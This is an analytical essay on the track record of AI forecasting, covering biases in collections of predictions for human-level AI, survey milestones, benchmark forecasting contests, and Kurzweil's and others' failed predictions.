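The other idea is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. A date that far off is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check it. The data gave this idea some support. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 (34 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39 percent). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures.

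### The mistake about experts

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet column. AI Impacts noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. One column recorded how each forecaster had arrived at the date, with eight possible entries, including "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". "Expert authority" seems to have meant that the forecast relied on an expert's unexplained judgment, whether the forecaster's own or somebody else's. Exactly 62 predictions had that label, the same as the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

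An AI researcher who backed up his date with a calculation could therefore count as a non-expert, while a journalist who repeated a researcher's opinion counted as an expert. Brad Darrach, the reporter who wrote the *Life* article, counted as an expert and Ben Goertzel as a non-expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil were in both groups because they had explained their reasoning only sometimes.

AI Impacts thought only about ten of the 95 labels were obviously wrong as a guide to expertise, though it had other doubts about 30 more. The labels were therefore somewhat informative, but too unreliable to show that experts and non-experts give the same dates. Armstrong and colleagues repeated that claim in their 2014 paper, with a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Those figures rely on the same labels, so they don't support the claim either. The results for the whole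 set of 95 and the test of the Maes-Garreau law don't use the labels, so they are unaffected.

AI Impacts then sorted the forecasters by the work they actually did, and Armstrong recalculated the figures:

| Group | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
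| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers, who work directly on building general intelligence, were twice as likely as other AI researchers to give a date 10 to 25 years away. People outside all three fields mostly expected a long wait. The groups seem to differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse".

He still saw a clear preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the last. That claim seems too strong for the ordinary AI researchers, who chose dates more than 75 years away almost as often. The preference also looks weaker overall than it did in 2012. In the original data, about 36 percent of all dates fell in a ten-year window, from 16 to 25 years ahead. In the new figures, the same share fell in a window about 50 percent wider.

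None of this shows which group was more accurate. It shows only that the original evidence for dismissing experts was faulty.

### Whose forecasts are in the collection?

AI Impacts also removed duplicates from the list, along with repeat forecasts made by the same person within ten years, surveys recorded as one person's prediction, and entries that weren't really about general AI. It then added some forecasts the collectors had missed, bringing the total to 65.

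Muehlhauser looked at where those 65 came from and found that 46 of them, about 70 percent, belonged to three groups:

| Group | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| The earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 |
| Futurists who knew each other from the 1990s, many through the same mailing lists | 18 |
| People whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 | 23 |

The futurists had been discussing these questions among themselves for years, so their 18 dates are not independent. Kruel asked his interviewees roughly the same questions within two years, which makes that group more like a single survey. The collectors' search was also not neutral, because they worked for MIRI, which had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. One of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was among the futurists. Muehlhauser suspects that collectors with friends in machine learning might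 have found quite different forecasts.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, counting both surveys and individual statements.

Even a perfect search would find too many early dates, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish. Someone who thinks it will transform the world in ten years may write a book about it, while someone who expects it in 150 years will probably write about something else. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and expect AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, since it affects their subject. If the other five don't, a collector who read all ten books would find five forecasts, all of them before 2050.

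Collectors can add to the problem. They recorded Kurzweil's side of his bet with Kapor, that a machine would pass the test by 2029, but not Kapor's prediction that none would. Similarly, in *AI timeline predictions*, a 2012 blog post about the same data, Armstrong noted that nobody before the 1990s had given a date more than fifty years away. He explained that early skeptics were very willing to call AI impossible. That opinion doesn't appear on a graph of predicted dates because it has no date.

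AI Impacts estimated the size of this effect by comparing public statements with surveys, which include similar people regardless of their views. The median dates in the surveys were later by less than a decade, at a very rough estimate.

Selection probably also happens earlier, when people choose their careers, because someone who thinks human-level AI is achievable soon is more likely to work on it. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, and 2101 for people outside the field, though there were only six of them. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* concludes that researchers' forecasts are probably too early by decades. The two groups of researchers disagree mostly about how long AI could take. According to AI Impacts, the most optimistic people in each group gave dates only about five years apart, while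 the dates from the least optimistic differed by sixty years or more.

But AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* lists explanations for the gap other than bias. The AGI researchers may be wrong because people commonly underestimate how long their own projects will take, or right because they are close enough to the work to see something that others will learn later.

Later events give the second explanation some support. Sarma and colleagues note that between 2022 and 2023, the date in AI Impacts' surveys for machines that could do every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The wider field was moving toward the enthusiasts, but this doesn't prove them right, because enthusiasm can spread without being correct, and the surveys used their own definition. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes the same difficulty in judging forecasts by the heads of AI companies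 today. They have obvious reasons to be optimistic and have been too optimistic, but they have also been among the most accurate about recent progress.

### What expired dates leave out

Suppose the collection were complete and unbiased. Anyone who graded it before human-level AI arrived would still get a misleading result, because the early dates expire first. Imagine five people who made forecasts in 2000, and suppose that human-level AI will in fact arrive in 2030:

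| Forecaster | Date given | Status in 2026 | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2010 | Failed | 20 years too early |
| B | 2020 | Failed | 10 years too early |
| C | 2030 | Open | None |
| D | 2040 | Open | 10 years too late |
| E | 2050 | Open | 20 years too late |

These people are unbiased as a group, since their errors average zero. But in 2026 only A's and B's dates have passed. A grader who checks those two will find them already 16 and 6 years too early, and will report that every forecast failed, by at least 11 years on average. D's and E's errors are just as large, but nobody can discover them until the machine exists.

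Until human-level AI arrives, a forecast whose date has passed can only have been too early. In 2026, all the expired forecasts of almost any group, including an excellent one, would therefore be too early.

A better method is to start with everyone who answered a question at a particular time, including those who gave distant dates. Judged this way, the 1972 survey of computer scientists shows a bad record, but a much better one than the famous forecasts suggest. About three fifths expected human-level AI within fifty years, and all of them had been proved wrong by 2022. The rest expected it to take longer and have not yet been proved wrong.

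The same effect undermines Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between failed predictions and the rest. They thought the similarity between the two sets made it likely that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose people make forecasts in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, always divided evenly between 10, 20 and 30 years ahead. By 2011, three 10-year forecasts, two 20-year forecasts and one 30-year forecast have failed. Half of the failures are therefore 10-year forecasts, compared with a third of all forecasts.

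If forecasters' habits never changed, failed forecasts should predict shorter waits than the full set. Armstrong and Sotala found the two sets alike, which suggests, if anything, that habits had changed.

AI Impacts found that forecasts made before and after 2000 predicted similar waits for human-level AI, and that the remaining differences could easily be due to chance. The exception was the six public forecasts from before 1980. All six predicted it in less than 30 years, the median wait across all the forecasts collected. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64.

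People in 1995 and 2010 expected about the same wait for human-level AI. This can be reasonable, though it may look as if the later forecasters learned nothing from the fifteen years in between. Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI has a 3 percent chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it hasn't arrived after 23 years is 0.97²³, or about 50 percent, so the median arrival date is 23 years away. If ten years pass without it and nothing else changes the forecaster's mind, the median is still 23 years away. A forecaster who takes each year without it as evidence that the problem is hard, as in Tom Davidson's model, would expect a longer wait than before.

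### Do past failures count against present dates?

Many people argue that because forecasters have been wrong about AI since the 1950s, they are probably wrong now. The best support for this argument is the research Armstrong and Sotala summarize on when experts have good judgment. Experts do well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly, get quick feedback, can break the problem into parts and have an objective way to analyze it, but badly when the task is unique and feedback is late or missing.

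Predicting when human-level AI will arrive is close to the worst case for expert judgment. The event will happen only once, and most forecasters will retire or die before they learn how accurate they were. Armstrong and Sotala found that only one of the ten features in the research on expert judgment clearly favors AI forecasters, which is that people expect them to make some errors.

Skill at building computers does not make someone good at predicting progress in AI. Armstrong and colleagues examined the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which predicted that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. The organizers knew as much about computing as anyone, and some had built working machines or programming languages. They had often solved hard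 problems by starting with a simple model and adding to it, and they apparently assumed that this would work again. But their years of feedback had been about what computers could calculate, so they had none about how hard it is to get a computer to understand English.

The computers of 1955 already gave reason for doubt. The IBM 701, a leading machine of the time, had 73,728 bits of memory, less than a ten-thousandth of what Turing had thought his test would need. Armstrong and colleagues point out that anyone hoping to build AI on such a machine had to assume that most of what the brain does is unnecessary. They don't think this assumption was obviously wrong at the time, but nobody had shown that it was right.

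Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish between "grind", which takes steady work and money, and "insight", which takes ideas that nobody has had yet. Only grind is fairly predictable, which is also why McCarthy refused to name a date. Mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers that has been open since the nineteenth century, even though their goal is precisely defined, unlike human-level AI. The distinction helps explain why Bostrom's dates for supercomputers came true while dates for human-level AI kept failing. Forecasters who extend a trend have to show that only grind remains, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many did not try to show this.

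The main reply is that a correct forecast would also have come after a long series of failures. Inventors failed to build a powered airplane for decades before 1903, and they have failed to build a perpetual motion machine for centuries. In 1902 the two records would have looked much alike, though physics allowed only the airplane. Every forecast of a date before 2026 would have failed whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or in 2100, so those failures give no reason to prefer the later date.

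Failed forecasts of human-level AI are also much weaker evidence of overconfidence than the same number of failed forecasts about different things, because they all depend on the same event. Suppose six researchers in 1970 each gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2000. If an even chance was exactly right, all six forecasts would fail together half the time. Six independent forecasts with the same odds would all fail only one time in 64, so if they did, we could conclude that the forecasters were badly overconfident.

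Past failures count heavily against a forecaster who uses the same reasoning as before. Simon based his date on a few early programs and the assumption that progress would continue. Someone who makes that argument today about a new set of programs should explain why it will work this time. A forecaster with better evidence should be judged separately, though every generation has thought its evidence was better. Armstrong allowed in his 2012 post that AI might be imminent this time and that modern experts might have more information. He thought it more likely that they shared their predecessors' biases, because they were giving such similar dates. That argument is weaker now, since the groups that pollsters and forecasting sites have followed mostly expect a shorter wait than they did in 2012.

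AI Impacts is less critical of expert judgment. It notes that experts predict some things well, as physicists did with the Higgs boson, and that a group's forecasts can be useful even when most of its members are wrong by decades. It guesses that predicted dates for human-level AI are less reliable than many kinds of forecast but still fairly informative, though nobody has measured how much less reliable they are.

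If a forecaster's median is 2045 and his judgment turns out to be poor, 2030 and 2080 both become more plausible. Armstrong and Sotala likewise concluded from their data that everyone should be much less certain about when AI will arrive. People who distrust the experts often assume instead that human-level AI must be far away. One commenter on *AI timeline predictions* decided that if even the experts didn't know, he should ignore the subject in all his decisions. Another replied that ignoring it is also a decision about AI, and that unreliable experts are a reason to widen the range of dates in both directions.

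## How accurate have forecasts of nearer milestones been?

Forecasters have also predicted hundreds of smaller events on the way to human-level AI, such as a certain score on a mathematics test or a program that wins at poker. Many of these forecasts can now be checked, and they could have been too early or too late, whereas a predicted date for human-level AI that has already passed can only have been too early. Since about 2021, most forecasters have underestimated progress on written tests. They have more often overestimated progress in robots and driverless cars.

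### Scoring a set of forecasts

The Brier score for a set of forecasts is the average of their squared errors. Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 contains a small real example. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media, whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from its models in several areas. The median answers score as follows:

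| Area | Chance of a higher rating | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16 |
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | 30% | Yes | (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49 |
| Acting without human control | 65% | Yes | (1 − 0.65)² = 0.12 |

The average score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent. The main reason for the poor result is the weapons forecast, where many respondents doubted that a model could give much help to people without expert training.

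Some researchers now convert the Brier score to a scale on which higher is better, without changing how forecasters rank. On the Forecasting Research Institute's version, described in Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, perfect foresight scores 100 percent and always answering 50 percent scores 50 percent.

Three questions are too few to reveal a bias, meaning a tendency to miss in one direction. If someone gives median dates for twenty milestones, about ten should arrive before their dates and ten after. If seventeen arrive early, the forecaster probably underestimates progress. An overconfident forecaster may not be biased, but gives ranges that are too narrow, so too many results fall outside them on both sides. Either test can mislead when the milestones depend on each other, because one breakthrough could bring all seventeen forward.

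### The milestones of the 2016 survey

In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the 352 researchers also estimated when AI would reach 32 particular milestones. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, checked them for the magazine *Asterisk* in 2023 and compared them with the answers to the same questions in 2022. These are some of the results:

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Reached, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
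| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | No |
| Match the top students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | No |
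| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | No |

Alexander counted six milestones that the 2016 respondents had expected too early and six too late. Only one outcome, humans' continued lead over AI at the video game *Angry Birds*, fell outside their 90 percent range. He called this accuracy "mind-boggling".

The balance is less exact than it sounds. By the dates in his table, the respondents expected eight milestones too early, though three of those arrived within about a year of the forecast. He also treats two milestones, transcribing accented speech and building a 3D model from a video, as reached in one table and unreached in another. The exactly correct forecast for the history essay comes from one of the two ways the survey asked the question. The survey's paper combined the answers to both and gave 2026.

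Some much larger errors have appeared since 2023. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best student scored 90. The 2016 respondents had expected this in 2051. AI has also reached the theorem milestone, forty years before their date, if the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture that OpenAI credits to GPT-5.6 Sol holds up. Alexander could not have found these errors in 2023, because a forecast that something will happen in 2051 can look wrong before then only if it happens early.

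Physical milestones, by contrast, have come later than forecast. Robots began folding laundry in company demonstrations in 2024, but slowly, so the forecast for that task was at least three years too early.

The 2022 respondents did far worse than their predecessors. By the time Alexander checked, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all sooner than the respondents expected. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of coming so soon. Some had happened before the survey. The median forecast for beating a World Series of Poker champion was 2027, but a program had done it in 2019.

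Perhaps a question about something that had already happened confused people. But about three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five more milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years. The order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones correlated only weakly with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

Alexander suspects that people choose a waiting time that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, whatever year it is. In 2016 respondents put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten, and hard ones about fifty. Many of the medium tasks took about six years, so the forecasts looked very accurate. Respondents in 2022 gave similar waiting times for the same tasks, which by then were months away or already done.

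The data partly support him. The typical date moved three years later between the surveys. It would not have moved if people had kept predicting the same date, and it would have moved six years later if they had kept predicting the same number of years away. But respondents had clearly learned something about mathematics, because they brought the Putnam date forward by 24 years.

### Forecasts of test scores

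Test scores are easier to grade than milestones because nobody has to decide whether an essay is good enough. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted the best AI scores on two difficult tests a year later. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. MATH consists of problems from competitions for strong high school students. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence gives the results:

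| Test | Best score before the contest | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |

The forecasters expected a gain of about 6 points on MATH, and the gain was 43. They had considered any score above 20 percent extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress. The test's creators had also written that larger models alone would not bring substantial progress.

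Steinhardt got feedback from test scores each year, and his forecasts improved quickly. In mid-2022 he published forecasts for July 2023, each as a probability distribution. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle.

Other forecasters were slower to adjust. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages over four months, with rewards both for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that then occurred:

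| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3 percent chance has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. A forecast of 8.6 percent scores 0.84, which is hardly better.

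These forecasters were too optimistic about two technologies outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much as the machines did.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. But as individuals they failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast did better than most of its members, though there was no sign that it beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules, so the result doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the AI scores.

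Both groups also badly underestimated spending. They expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that Google spent about $191 million training Gemini Ultra, which it announced in December 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, LEAP, has made similar errors. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so the 2026 forecast missed by only about three. The experts expected about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. A reader pointed out that earlier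 models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 raised the number that AI had ever solved by only two.

METR's time horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on April 20, 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR's chart showed 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed.

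People who expect human-level AI soon have done better on such questions. Half of the AI Digest respondents expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
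| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |

The forecasts were nearly exact on two tests, underestimated progress on two and overestimated it on one. Many had thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores on Cybench, since a model that does well on it might also help attackers.

### What the Metaculus tournament separated

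A tournament on Metaculus covered several kinds of AI progress, so it shows whether forecasters were wrong about AI in general or only about test scores. Open Philanthropy commissioned it in 2019, with 111 questions about outcomes from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers, and Prieto (2023) analyzed the forecasts for those 69 in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

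Each forecast was a spread of probability over possible values, such as the best score on a test by a given date. Prieto looked at where the true value fell in each spread. If forecasters have no bias, about a tenth of the true values should fall in each tenth of the spread, which is what Prieto found across all the questions.

But this overall result came from errors that cancelled out. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but that error could be due to chance.

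One reading is that AI was getting better at tests faster than it was affecting the world, but Prieto doubts that the questions can support this. Some questions on computing power concerned the TOP500 list of supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on progress. Most questions came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon after.

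The forecasts were not very accurate in any category. Prieto scored them on a scale where zero is no better than spreading probability evenly over the whole permitted range. The tournament's average was 0.7, compared with 2.2 for all questions of this type on Metaculus, even though the tournament offered prize money. About 30 percent of the forecasts did worse than an even spread. Forecasts on questions that took two years to settle were no less accurate than those on questions that took less than one.

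### Kurzweil's grades

Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made detailed predictions about everyday life in 2009, 2019 and later years. Armstrong and colleagues split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and had nine volunteers grade them in random order. The volunteers made 531 judgments, of which 42 percent were "true" or "weakly true", 46 percent "false" or "weakly false", and the rest undecided. A later group of 34 volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019 more harshly.

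| Grader | Year predicted | Number of predictions | Right or nearly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | About 24% |

The gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers comes mostly from how loosely they read the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counts this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods on their sleeves. He defends a prediction about displays that project images into the eye by pointing out that he never said they would be common. He did say that three-dimensional chips would be common, and he counts that as correct too, but IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* objects that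 these chips were a niche product.

Kurzweil also said that his predictions were for decades, not exact years, so he counted a technology that was a few years away as "essentially correct". Lenient dates can't explain the whole gap, because the volunteers accepted anything that had come true by 2011. The volunteers were also told to consider whether a prediction would have been useful to someone planning for the future in 1999, a test Kurzweil did not apply. For example, a prediction of computers in clothing would hardly have led someone to plan for a phone in a pocket.

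The volunteers' method also has a flaw. *Assessing Kurzweil* notes that a grader who misunderstands an unclear prediction will probably mark it false, since most random claims about the future are false. But the volunteers had less reason than Kurzweil to want a particular answer, so their figure is the better estimate.

Armstrong and colleagues found 42 percent impressive for a ten-year forecast, since many of the predictions were quite specific. They were less impressed by Kurzweil's grading of his own predictions, which suggested that he does not learn much from his mistakes. They recommend trusting his trend lines for computing more than his judgment about how people will use computers.

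His worst predictions for 2019 were about virtual reality. Every volunteer who graded them rejected the claims that a convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available and that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images.

### Cars, robots, games and money

Kurzweil also expected self-piloting cars and intelligent highways by 2009. The public could not hail a driverless car until October 2020, when Waymo opened its service in part of the Phoenix area. Forecasters in the industry did no better. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla started its robotaxi service in June 2025, with a handful of cars in Austin and an employee in each.

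Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2016 were more cautious and predicted that AI would be able to drive a truck by 2027. That date may be about right. The company Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025, though it soon put an observer back in the cab.

| Subject | Usual error | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language and mathematics tests | Expected too little | Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 tournament, LEAP |
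| Video games | Expected too much | 2016 survey |
| Robotics | Expected too much | 2016 survey |
| Driverless cars | Expected too much | Kurzweil, Musk |
| Computing power and numbers of papers | Expected too much | Metaculus tournament |
| AI companies' revenue | Expected too little | AI Digest survey |
| Public concern about AI | Expected too much | AI Digest survey |

The video game errors may reflect companies' interests more than the difficulty of the games. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of the *StarCraft II* players on the game's European servers, but it had not clearly beaten the best players. DeepMind then moved on to other problems. Forecasters rarely consider that a milestone can go unmet because nobody is trying very hard to reach it.

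The errors about physical machines are harder to explain, since companies spent billions of dollars on driverless cars throughout this period. Developers can let a language model fail a thousand times in an afternoon with little consequence, but they can't safely do the same with a car, because one failure may kill someone.

The largest error on economic effects was about revenue. The AI Digest respondents expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have produced only $19.2 billion.

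Public concern grew less than the same respondents thought it would. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 percent did.

### Were distant dates too early and benchmark dates too late?

Together with the failed forecasts of Simon, Good and Minsky, these results suggest that people expect human-level AI too early and the next test result too late. But only the errors about tests are good evidence of bias, because those forecasts could have missed in either direction.

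Even so, the benchmark errors amount to one or two surprises, not dozens. The forecasts in Steinhardt's contest, AI Impacts' 2022 survey and the 2022 tournament all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so someone who failed to foresee it would have been wrong about MATH, MMLU and high school essays together.

Some forecasts of nearer milestones have been too early. Simon predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Prieto mentions an analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI that had come due by July 2021, which found weak evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. Most of the underestimates of progress are from the years since then.

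They also come mostly from broad panels of experts and superforecasters. The AI Digest respondents were fairly accurate on most tests, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025. The early dates for human-level AI also came from enthusiasts. So the pattern comes partly from comparing enthusiasts' forecasts about human-level AI with more cautious people's forecasts about tests.

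One person could still make both errors. A forecaster might think that AI must pass five more hard tests to reach human level and will pass one every four years, which puts human-level AI 20 years away. If AI actually passes one every two years but has fifteen to pass, it will take 30 years. The forecaster will have been too pessimistic about every test and still have expected human-level AI ten years too early. The researchers who thought chess would reveal the core of intelligence also overestimated how much one test represents, and predicting scores accurately does not correct that mistake.

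### From test scores to human-level AI

RE-Bench shows that AI can match human experts on a test without being able to do all the work the test represents. METR designed it to measure whether AI could automate AI research, with a score of 1 representing the performance of human experts. By the end of 2025 the best reported score was 1.13, although that came from only five of the seven tasks. AI companies still kept their human researchers. The tasks have clear goals and quick feedback, and they rarely require several things to happen at once. Researchers at an AI company have to work with millions of lines of existing code and choose what to try next.

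Forecasters disagree widely about how much such scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was then about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away.

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to study this disagreement directly. They gave eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters several hypothetical test results and asked how much each result would speed up AI progress and change society. This separates the two steps, because everyone starts from the same results and forecasts only what would follow. The study was a pilot with 18 people, and its forecasts can be scored only if AI produces the results they assume.

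In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's scores on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of the risk of a catastrophe for humanity by 2100. Those estimates did not cover the date of human-level AI, but the AI Digest respondents' accuracy was just as weakly correlated with their dates for HLMI.

Milestone results should still change some people's dates. LEAP's median expert expected AGI in 2050, if it comes this century, and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at programming and long software tasks. An expert who chose 2050 by assuming slow progress on such tasks now has a reason to choose an earlier year. Another may have chosen 2050 because most jobs depend on things no benchmark measures, and a higher score on LiveCodeBench Pro gives that person little reason to change the date.
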